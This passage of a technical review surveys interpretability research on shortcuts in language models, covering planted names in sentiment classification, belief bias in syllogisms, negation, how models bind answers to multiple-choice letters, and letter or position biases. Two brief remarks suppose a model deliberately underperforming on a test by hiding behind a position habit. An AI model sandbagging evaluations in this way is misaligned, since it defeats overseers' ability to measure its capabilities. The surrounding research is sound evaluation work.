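Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. It happens in late layers, but the evidence comes early because GPT-2 can attend only to earlier tokens. If a reviewer praises the cast and then admits to falling asleep, the vector at the actor's name can already favour *positive* but can't contain anything about falling asleep. The later words can still outweigh the name at the final position. GPT-2 correctly labelled 54% of positive reviews that contained the Bad actor's name.

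Models trained with other names or frequencies relied on different heads, but nearly all of these were also in the last two or three layers. A few components produced most of the effect when the cue was frequent. When it was rare, more components contributed, and the most important head barely distinguished the planted name from a random one.

This circuit alone reproduces 57% of the Bad actor's effect on positive reviews. On negative reviews, where that name raises accuracy, it reproduces 69% (11.4 of 16.6 points). Only the name differs between the runs, so the remaining 43% and 31% must also come from the name but reach the output by other routes. The later MLP layers are likely candidates. The name could also change how the model processes the words that follow it, which patching only the circuit would miss. These percentages are based on accuracy, so the circuit's share of the logit difference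 could differ.

### Finding the cue and switching it off

The researchers then turned this mechanism into a way of finding shortcuts, called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects every head whose output at the final position shifts the logit difference by more than a set threshold. It then gives each input token *i* a score:

HTA(*i*) = sum over the selected heads of *A*(*i*) × LD(*x*(*i*) *W*).

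Here *A*(*i*) is the head's attention weight from the final position to token *i*, *x*(*i*) is the residual stream at that token before the head's layer, and *W* is the matrix that the head applies to its input. LD is the logit difference between the two labels. A token gets a high score only if the head attends to it *and* extracts label information from it. For example, a name with an attention weight of 0.5 and a logit difference of 4 scores 2.0, while a comma with a similar attention weight of 0.4 but a logit difference of 0.1 scores only 0.04.

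Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients, on 1,000 positive reviews. HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA separated the two sets of scores more widely, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing the shortcut beforehand. It also needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand altered copies of each review.

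HTA also found a cue that nobody had planted. In a review that ended with the rating "4/10", it gave its highest score to "10", where the rating becomes clear. However, a high score doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because HTA scores positions rather than words. If a model processes a whole sentence properly and collects the result at the full stop, HTA will highlight the full stop.

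Switching off the selected heads removed most of the shortcut. These are the accuracies before and after in one model:

| | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 82.5% → 82.2% | 97.7% → 89.4% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative reviews | 72.5% → 73.1% | 31.6% → 61.8% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The ACAC fell from 30 to 6, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. The shortcut remained mainly in negative reviews, where the Good actor's name still lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The Bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points.

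In BERT, by contrast, removing the word-matching heads harmed generalisation. The difference makes sense because a model needs to match words to compare two sentences but doesn't need an actor's name to judge a review. ActorCorr may therefore be an unusually easy case. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only planted names, and they warn that later heads can compensate for those that are switched off.

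### Belief in syllogisms

A planted name can let a model skip the task, whereas a believable conclusion can interfere with a procedure the model is already carrying out. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) reports evidence of such interference in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." A syllogism's validity depends only on its form.

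They removed the last word and measured the logit of the right answer, C, minus the logit of the middle term, B. They studied GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 small did much worse at the task, and used only letters at first so that the model's knowledge of the world couldn't help or hurt. They found four stages:

1. Some heads repeat the first premise. After "all A are", they promote B, which is wrong.
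2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. Layer 11 head 10 uses this information to write a signal *against* B at the position of C.
4. Further heads carry the information to the final position, and the model's preference moves from B to C.

The circuit corrects an error that comes from simple copying. The evidence for stage 3 is fairly direct. Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to the head's matrices for all 26 letters and found that the head strongly lowers the logit of whichever letter it attends to. Keeping only the circuit's heads and mean-ablating the others fully restored the model's performance on letters, and ablating the circuit reduced it. Both results held when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All … are" to "Each … is".

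The next tests used syllogisms with real words. Some had true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others had false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Ablating the circuit reduced performance on both. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false.

Kim and colleagues conclude that belief contaminates the reasoning through additional heads that carry commonsense knowledge, but the last result doesn't show this by itself. Removing the heads outside the circuit made the model do worse with false premises. If those heads only interfered, removing them should have helped, so at least some of them must contribute to the right answer.

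A separate test gives better support for contamination. In these syllogisms, the subject of the first premise shouldn't affect the choice between C and B. Changing the subject reduced the logit difference by an average of 0.00 with letters and 0.66 with real words, and 0.66 is about three times the baseline. With a spread of ±1.27, the real-word effect must have varied a lot between examples. The test shows that the subject word influences the choice when it shouldn't, but neither the test nor the main analysis, which does name layer 11 head 10, identifies the heads responsible for this influence.

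Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that models not trained to follow instructions can produce valid conclusions by accident rather than by logic. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," a model can reach "Sam made dinner" by choosing the name that hasn't been repeated and copying the words that followed it. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," the same rule produces "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. In tests on 13 such models, most usually gave the predicted answer to both kinds of prompt.

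Chan and colleagues include the syllogism study among those whose assumptions they question, though they didn't test syllogisms. Their worry applies fairly well to "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", because C is the only term that occurs once, so a rule that suppresses repeated terms would complete it correctly. Such a rule can't fully describe GPT-2 Medium, which scored only 4% on another valid form, "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are C", where C also occurs only once before the model has to supply it. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 unconditionally valid forms, but not on invalid ones. An invalid prompt such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" would help show whether the circuit responds to validity or just to repetition.

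Similar suppression appeared in Pythia models of 410 million parameters or more and in Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen 2.5 suppressed the middle term at the final position instead. Llama's accuracy was 100% with letters as terms, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones, which fits the idea that content interferes with reasoning.

### Validity and plausibility in larger models

Belief bias also appears in larger models that have had instruction training. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found a significant bias in most of them, though only in their behaviour. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, also looked at the activations. They asked ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, whether syllogisms were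 valid. Their measure of bias, the content effect, is the average advantage that a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer. It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility determines every answer. Qwen2.5-32B did as follows:

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 100.0% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 0.35 |
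| Reasoning step by step | 98.7% | 93.1% | 86.6% | 100.0% | 0.10 |

The researchers then computed a "validity" direction by subtracting the model's average activation when it answered "invalid" from its average activation when it answered "valid". They computed a "plausibility" direction in the same way from judgements about whether single statements were true. In two Qwen models, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had little similarity to control directions for harmlessness and for the relation between broader and narrower terms.

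Adding the plausibility direction could change a model's judgement about validity, and adding the validity direction could change its judgement about plausibility. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to show larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues used this to build steering vectors that separate the two concepts, which reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

Part of the similarity may arise because the directions were defined by grouping the syllogisms by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. A biased model calls more of the plausible arguments valid, so its "valid" group will contain more plausible conclusions. The steering results are still good evidence that the two judgements share something in these models, but they don't show which heads produce it. The shared part might be the kind of contamination that Kim and colleagues propose,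 or a signal for "yes, this is right" close to the output that both judgements use.

### Negation and hypothesis-only cues

Inference datasets contain unintended single-word cues. A standard way to detect them is to train a model on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. As *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) explains, this model shouldn't be able to do the task, so success indicates that the hypotheses contain cues to the labels. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports accuracies of up to 67% on SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, about twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. *HypoNLI* (2020) attributes the bias mainly to surface patterns that occur more often with some labels than with others.

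All this evidence concerns behaviour and data. A limited search in October 2026 found no circuit-level account of hypothesis-only cues, or of negation words as a cue for *contradiction*. As with planted names, the model can use these cues without comparing two sentences. Late heads might therefore read them much as GPT-2's label heads read an actor's name, but this is a guess.

The closest circuit work is on sentence completion, where models tend to make the opposite mistake and answer as if "not" were absent. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models were right on 45–58% of these prompts and 92–97% of the versions without "not". But adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the models were processing the negation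 even when they answered incorrectly.

Zhou and colleagues blame "shortcut attention heads" in the middle and late layers, which promote words associated with the concept regardless of the "not". They disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the layer was chosen for working best on the same prompts. In narrower tests on Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 worsened the handling of negation, but disabling it around layer 17 helped. This suggests that the model had a working mechanism for negation, which a shortcut partly overrode a few layers later.

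*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces GPT-2 small's sensitivity to negation to attention heads in layers 4 to 6. The evidence is weaker, because ablating these heads raised the negation score on the paper's own sentences but slightly lowered it on an external test set. The score also counts it as a success when the same word becomes more likely after the phrase is negated, so either change is hard to interpret.

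Recent models still often ignore "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Across six open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it had been more confident in it.

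Yoon and colleagues examined the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 12B. In that model, negation weakens attention heads that retrieve the original answer and activates MLP neurons that promote an alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". If the original answer has strong support, this suppression can be too weak to overturn it. The evidence for the two closed models is only behavioural.

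## How a model turns an answer into a letter

In the film-review experiment, where GPT-2 answered with a letter, "A" always meant negative and "B" always meant positive. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, the meaning of each letter changes from question to question, so "B" may stand for carbon dioxide in one and Napoleon in the next. A model must therefore find the option with the right content and then output the letter beside it. Researchers call the second step symbol binding.

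A model can fail at binding even when it has some of the knowledge it needs. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They scored each model once on the letter of the right answer and once on its text:

| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
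|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the middle model's advantage on text is small. A second test gives clearer evidence because it requires no knowledge. The model must choose which of four options matches a given word, and one of the options is that word. Only the largest model beat guessing. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned that the answer should be a letter but not how to pick the right one.

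In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a similar task, with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and four colours as options. Every model they tested could always produce the colour as a word, so a wrong letter had to come from the multiple-choice format. They also tested copies of Olmo 7B saved at different points in training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100%, though some later copies still did poorly on harder questions.

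### The circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues traced binding in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They used six MMLU topics that the model handles well, and measured how much each component directly favours the right letter over the others:

net effect = contribution to the right letter's logit − average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D.

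If a head adds 2.0 to B and 0.4 to each of the other three letters, the average is 0.8, so its net effect when B is right is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. Subtracting the average leaves out components that only favour letters over other words.

Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, produced 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question's answer. The heads fall into four rough groups:

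- **Correct-letter heads** attend from the final token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
- **Single-letter heads** attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- **Amplification heads** sit late in the network and attend to the last few tokens of the prompt.

The letter B comes before the text of option B, so nothing stored at the letter can show that its own option is right. A later letter can carry information about earlier options, and one head may use this route. Information about which option is right must therefore reach the correct-letter heads mainly through their queries at the final token.

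Path patching into those queries identified six earlier heads. Three of them, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, attend to the last tokens of the correct option's text. The most prominent, layer 24 head 18, writes little to the letters directly, but patching it has a large effect on the answer, as expected if it works through other heads. Content gatherers sometimes split their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The other three heads attend to the end of the prompt and may strengthen the content gatherers' signal.

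The proposed circuit works as follows:

1. MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network store, at each letter's position, which letter it is.
2. Content gatherers bring information from the end of the right option to the final token.
3. Correct-letter heads use that information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output.
4. Amplification heads strengthen the result.

Causal evidence supports the link between content gatherers and correct-letter heads, but Lieberum and colleagues inferred the amplification step from where the heads involved are and what they attend to, and they present it as a hypothesis. Some of their patching results also remain unexplained. When the right answer was B, for example, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own made the right letter *less* likely.

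### Changing the labels and the layout

The signal a content gatherer passes on could represent "the letter B", "the second item in the list" or "the token at this position". To narrow this down, the researchers compressed the correct-letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which didn't weaken the heads' effect on the answer. In this space, the keys of the four letters form separate clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the cluster of the correct letter.

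They then altered the prompts and checked whether the same three dimensions still worked:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | Little difference |
| No introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels | A third to a half of the effect remains, measured by the log-probability of the right label |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model does poorly, and the correct-letter heads seem not to contribute |

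The signal is unlikely to be a fixed token position, because the prompts in each patching experiment had different lengths. It seems to encode partly an item's place in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. When the labels were numbers, the heads paid almost no attention to them, although the information the heads would have copied seemed to be intact.

The circuit carried over to the knowledge-free questions, where mostly the same components were responsible. Lieberum and colleagues tried to describe the correct-letter heads as a short program that finds the number of the right item and copies its label, but they concluded that this is only a first approximation.

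### When the letter becomes readable

Chinchilla is a closed model, so other researchers can't check these results in it. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three open ones: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They moved the right answer to a different place in the list, which changed the right letter but not the question. They then copied the final token's vector from one version into the other, one layer at a time.

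In Olmo, the answer switched to the new letter at layer 24 of 32 (numbered from 0), and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. Under the logit lens, the answer letters' scores rose most at layers 26 and 29, after the switch, so the final token's vector determined the answer before the letter could be read from it. The important layers were largely the same for the colour task, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text).

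In Olmo, only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer contributed noticeably to any answer letter's score, and mostly the same heads separated the right letter from the wrong ones. The MLP layers raised the scores of all four letters about equally.

Some heads worked mainly for particular letters. Similarly, most of the 13 important MLP layers in Chinchilla strongly supported one or two letters when those were the correct answer, but had little effect or even did some harm when another letter was correct. An apparently general ability to answer multiple-choice questions may therefore depend in part on components that each work for only some of the letters.

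Tests with unusual labels revealed an extra step. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle-to-late layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23. Neither model did this when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position.

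*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separated position from label more directly. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to identify the winning option, then shuffled the labels while leaving the option texts in place. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could still identify the winning option's position, but not its new letter. Close to the output, probes in late layers could identify the letter but not the position. This suggests that the models choose an option before they reach the word "Answer" and find its letter afterwards.

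The causal evidence for the early choice is mixed. Copying the probe's directions at that line break had almost no effect on the answer, but copying them at the final token had a strong effect. The early signal might be a by-product that the model doesn't use in that form. The evidence is stronger for a second probe, which reads at the end of each option whether that option is right. When the researchers copied this single value between runs, matching options by letter, they restored 75–87% of the original answer's logit in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen. A small signal at the end of each option can therefore steer the final letter, at least in Llama.

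### Decision heads

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, identify heads that read such a signal. They compared neutral prompts with prompts containing a misleading passage, looking for components whose output on the neutral prompt would restore the right answer. In each of four open models, one or two heads in the middle layers had by far the largest effect. In Llama 3 8B, it was layer 17 head 24. These "decision heads" attend from the final token mainly to the line break at the end of an option.

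In Llama, three dimensions capture about 85% of the variation in these heads' outputs. In those dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, again at the corners of a tetrahedron. The same four clusters already exist at the ends of the options before the heads read them. The heads therefore copy an option's identity rather than work out the answer.

Which option it copies depends on its attention, and Sun and colleagues found that one direction in the option's vector largely controls this. They approximate the attention score of option *j* as

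score(*j*) ≈ *c* × *q* × (*u* · *r*(*j*)),

where *c* is a constant, *q* measures how strongly the final token activates the head, *r*(*j*) is the vector at the end of option *j*, and *u* is the direction, which they call the option-routing feature. Since *c* and *q* are positive and the same for every option, the option with the largest value of *u* · *r*(*j*) gets the most attention. Artificially raising this feature at one option made all four models choose that option more often.

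Persuasive text changes the routing feature, so the decision heads attend to the option it promotes instead of the correct one. In Llama, restoring only the head's neutral attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output.

The heads also respond to legitimate evidence. Sun and colleagues used questions that could be answered only with extra context in the prompt. Copying one decision head's output from the run with that context into the run without it produced the answer the context supported in 44.6% of cases in Llama and 47.4% in Gemma 3 12B, but at most 6% in Qwen3 4B. Decision heads seem to be an ordinary part of choosing an option, though a single head has less influence in some models than in others.

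Both decision heads and correct-letter heads act at the final token, and both involve a tetrahedron, but Sun and colleagues distinguish them by what they read and what they copy:

| | Correct-letter heads | Decision heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to | The letter in front of the right option | The end of the chosen option |
| Copy | The letter | Which option it is |
| Where the tetrahedron appears | In the queries and keys, which determine attention | In the information that the head copies |

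They consider decision heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers. Lieberum and colleagues had left open how content gatherers select an option, and the routing feature offers an explanation for the newer models. Nobody seems to have traced decision heads into correct-letter heads within one model, so the complete route is still pieced together from different models. The four clusters inside the head could also represent the options' positions, their letters or both, because the second option is always option B when the labels run from A to D.

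Independent work also points to heads that read the ends of options. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found "select-and-copy" heads in the middle layers of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Setting these heads' outputs to zero in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy to near chance. On HellaSwag, the same model answered 39.2% of questions correctly, but a score computed from the queries and keys of a single head picked the right option 64.0% of the time. The researchers chose that head using a small set of questions with known answers, and the model has no obvious way to identify it without them. The result still suggests that a correct choice in the middle layers can be lost before the output.

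### One question from reading to output

Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and the options are A, oxygen; B, carbon dioxide; C, nitrogen; and D, helium. The following trace combines findings from different models, and its numbers are invented.

**Reading the options.** By the line break after "carbon dioxide", the model has processed the question and the option together, and the vector there contains a signal of how well they fit. Other cues might also raise this signal, such as a word the option repeats from the question or an earlier passage that recommends the option. Wong and colleagues point out that in their colour task the right option is also the one mentioned in the question, so they checked their results on science questions.

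**Selecting an option.** At the final token, a decision head or content gatherer gives 60% of its attention to the end of option B, 25% to A, 10% to C and 5% to D. These weights depend on the options' scores, so an option whose place in the list raises its score gets more attention, just as it would if its content were right.

The final token's vector now contains something like "second option". Correct-letter heads use this to attend to the label "B" and copy it. The labels can interfere at this step, as they did when Chinchilla's options were labeled with numbers. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that the attention of certain copying heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, similarly varies with the set of labels.

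**Producing the output.** Say that the correct-letter heads add four times the attention weights above to the logits:

| | A (oxygen) | B (carbon dioxide) | C (nitrogen) | D (helium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the option | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Added by correct-letter heads | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Added by components that favour A | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.6** | **2.4** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

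The model answers B without the third row, but when that row is included, a preference for one letter makes it answer A, even though it had selected carbon dioxide.

The letter A alone doesn't show where the error arose, or whether the model gave a wrong answer on purpose. The decision heads' attention helps locate the error. If they attend mostly to "oxygen", something went wrong during reading or selection, and if they attend mostly to "carbon dioxide", the problem came later. The researcher can also shuffle the labels. If the model still chooses oxygen under its new letter, the cue lies in the option's text or its place in the list, but if it keeps answering A, the cue is the letter.

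## Preferences for a letter, a position or a telltale option

A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without working out the answers. It may favour a label, such as the letter A, or a place in the list, such as the last option. The right option may also stand out enough for the model to recognise it without the question. A single accuracy figure does not separate these three shortcuts from real knowledge.

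The telltale option is the least obvious of the three. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found many in a Ukrainian exam for appellate judge candidates. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Only the right one sounds like the Civil Code, so a model familiar with legal language could choose it without seeing the question.

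### Moving the correct option

Ovcharov's test hides the question and shows only the four options. It moves the correct option through all four slots in turn and keeps the wrong options in the same relative order. Suppose the model's choices ignore what the options say, and it picks slot *j* with frequency *q*(*j*). Its accuracy when the correct option is in slot *j* is then just *q*(*j*), so

accuracy(1) + accuracy(2) + accuracy(3) + accuracy(4) = *q*(1) + *q*(2) + *q*(3) + *q*(4) = 1.

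These are two invented models with the same habit:

| Correct option in | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, habit only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **1.00** |
| Model Y, habit and recognition | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | **1.60** |

Model X averages 0.25 across the four slots, the same as guessing. On an ordinary test with 40% of the right answers in slot 1 and 20% in each of the others, it would score 0.30 and appear to do better than guessing. Model Y identifies the correct option in 20% of questions and chooses by slot, as Model X does, in the other 80%, picking slot 1 half the time. Its accuracy for slot 1 is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60. If a model identifies the correct option in a share *r* of questions and otherwise chooses by slot, its accuracies for the four slots sum to 1 + 3*r*.

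A sum above one shows that the content of the options affected the choice. The question has to stay hidden, or the sum would also reflect the model's ability to answer it. The sum can also fall below one if the wrong options look more plausible than the right one.

Before running the test, Ovcharov tried to remove the telltale options. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the options for each of the exam's 11,990 questions in eight random orders, without the question. Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right at least five times, along with a few that had too many unreadable answers, which left 8,128. In August 2026, three other models took the slot test on 400 of these:

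| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 | 0.239–0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 | 0.325–0.389 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 | 0.461–0.542 |

Nova Pro's result is compatible with guessing. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong habit and some ability to recognise the right option. It scored 0.122 when that option came first and 0.650 when it came last. GPT-5.6 had almost no habit and recognised the right option most often. If the models worked like Model Y, Sonnet would have recognised the right option in about 14% of questions and GPT-5.6 in about 34%. A model told to underperform might also favour one position, and these four accuracies could not distinguish that from an ordinary habit.

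A correction that takes less compute uses the options in their published order. It calculates the score a model's mix of letters would get by itself and subtracts that from the model's actual score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the 8,128 questions without seeing them, but it answered A 92% of the time, and its mix of letters alone would score 28.7%. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, while its mix of letters would score 25.0%. Of the 12 models in the August runs that were not used in the filtering, only GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had corrected scores above 1.5 points.

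The models were probably not relying on simple surface features. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8% on the full exam, and searching for the options' wording in Ukrainian statutes scored 12.8%. The format of the options mattered more. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-choice options only refer to statements in the question, as in "i and iii". With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these. Recognising a telltale option therefore seems to take some knowledge of the law, even though it doesn't require reading the question.

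### Letter or place

The slot test can't show whether a model prefers a letter or a position, because the first option is always A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in a similar experiment that included the questions, where some models avoided D. The limit also applies to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Li, Li and colleagues put the right answers to MMLU questions in each slot from A to D. When the models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst slots was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, though GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions.

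To separate the two cues, a researcher has to change the labels:

| Change | If the model favours a letter | If the model favours a place |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels to D, C, B, A | The preference moves with the letter | The preference stays in the same slot |
| Replace the letters with other symbols | The preference may change | The preference stays in the same slot |
| Remove the labels | The preference disappears | The preference remains |

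Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute the bias mainly to letters. They tested 20 models and used the standard deviation of recall to measure how unevenly each one performed across the answer letters. Recall for B is the share of questions with the answer B that the model gets right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 with the usual labels, 5.1 with the labels in random order and 1.0 with no labels. Random order breaks the link between letter and position, so the remaining imbalance suggests a preference for certain letters.

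The test without labels is harder to interpret because it also removes symbol binding. A position preference that arises during binding would disappear along with a letter preference. Several models also kept a clear imbalance without labels, and in Llama 2 13B and 70B the imbalance rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues accept that models can have position preferences too, but found them much less regular.

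Their correction method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option beside it.

PriDe rotates the option texts so that each one appears beside each letter once, then averages the log probabilities the model gave each letter. Every letter is paired with the same texts, so any difference between the averages comes from the model's prior preference for certain letters.

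Suppose a model's prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and its belief is 0.7 in carbon dioxide and 0.3 in oxygen. With carbon dioxide at A, multiplying the prior by the belief gives 0.56 and 0.06, which rescale to probabilities of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. With the texts swapped, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. The model answers A both times. Averaging the logarithms of each letter's two probabilities, then exponentiating and rescaling, recovers the prior of 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the second pair of probabilities by this prior and rescaling recovers the belief of 0.7 in carbon dioxide.

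PriDe can estimate the prior from about 5% of the questions and apply the average to the rest, without knowing any right answers. However, it rotates the option texts while keeping A first, so the prior includes any preference for the first position, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that the prior closely matches the letters that models favour when reordering the options changes their answers. That supports PriDe as a correction, but each letter keeps the same position in those orderings too.

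Reversing the labels gave clearer evidence of a preference for letters in a test of models that process images as well as text. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured "A" whether the labels ran from A to D or from D to A, and favoured "1" with the numbers in either order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed preferences for both letters and positions.

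Ovcharov concludes that Sonnet 4.6's bias depends first on an option's position and second on its label. With the question hidden, the model chose the first slot 9.2% of the time under Latin letters, 9.8% under Cyrillic letters and 9.0% under numbers. Its rate for the last slot varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%. But the labels always ran in their usual order, so the first slot always had the first symbol of its series. LLaVA's preference for both "A" and "1" shows that a model can respond to a label being first in its series, wherever that label appears. Reversing the labels would test whether this explains Sonnet's results.

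Other results are less direct. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) used KL divergence to measure how far Claude 3 Haiku's choices were from an even spread over the four options. Removing the labels reduced it from 0.0191 to 0.0101, and randomising the option order reduced it to 0.0033. This might reflect a preference for certain positions, but an uneven answer key can also make a model's choices uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write questions and found that removing the labels made the models more likely to put the right answer first. Labels therefore can't be the only source of position preferences, at least when models write the options themselves.

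The evidence doesn't support a single source of these preferences across all models. Letters clearly matter in LLaVA and probably in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the results for Sonnet suggest that position matters more.

### The letter A in GPT-2

A circuit-level analysis could show whether a component favours a letter or reads from a position. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) attempted one in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It used five datasets with two to five options per question and kept only the questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large answered A on at least 97.6% of these questions in every dataset, and GPT-2 Small did so on 32–63%, depending on the dataset. The preference also appeared when the questions consisted of random characters or words.

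The researchers then examined the questions that the models had wrongly answered with A. They applied the logit lens to each MLP layer's output at the final token and subtracted the correct letter's logit from A's. The strongest push towards A came from late layers, such as layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. The last one or two layers pushed towards the correct letter, but too weakly to change the answer.

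Li and Gao traced this push to single rows of the layers' weight matrices. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum,

output = *k*(1) *v*(1) + *k*(2) *v*(2) + …,

where each value vector *v*(*n*) is a fixed row of the layer's output matrix and each *k*(*n*) is a number that the layer computes from its input. They took the ten largest terms in the layers they had identified and kept those that raised A's logit above the right letter's by more than 4. They located attention heads by the same difference in logits:

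| Model | Value vectors (layer, row) | Main attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9, 1853; 9, 2859 | Layer 8 head 1; layer 10 head 8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20, 3713 | Layer 18 head 12; layer 20 head 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 34, 1541; 34, 2103 | Layer 23 head 8; layer 30 head 0 |
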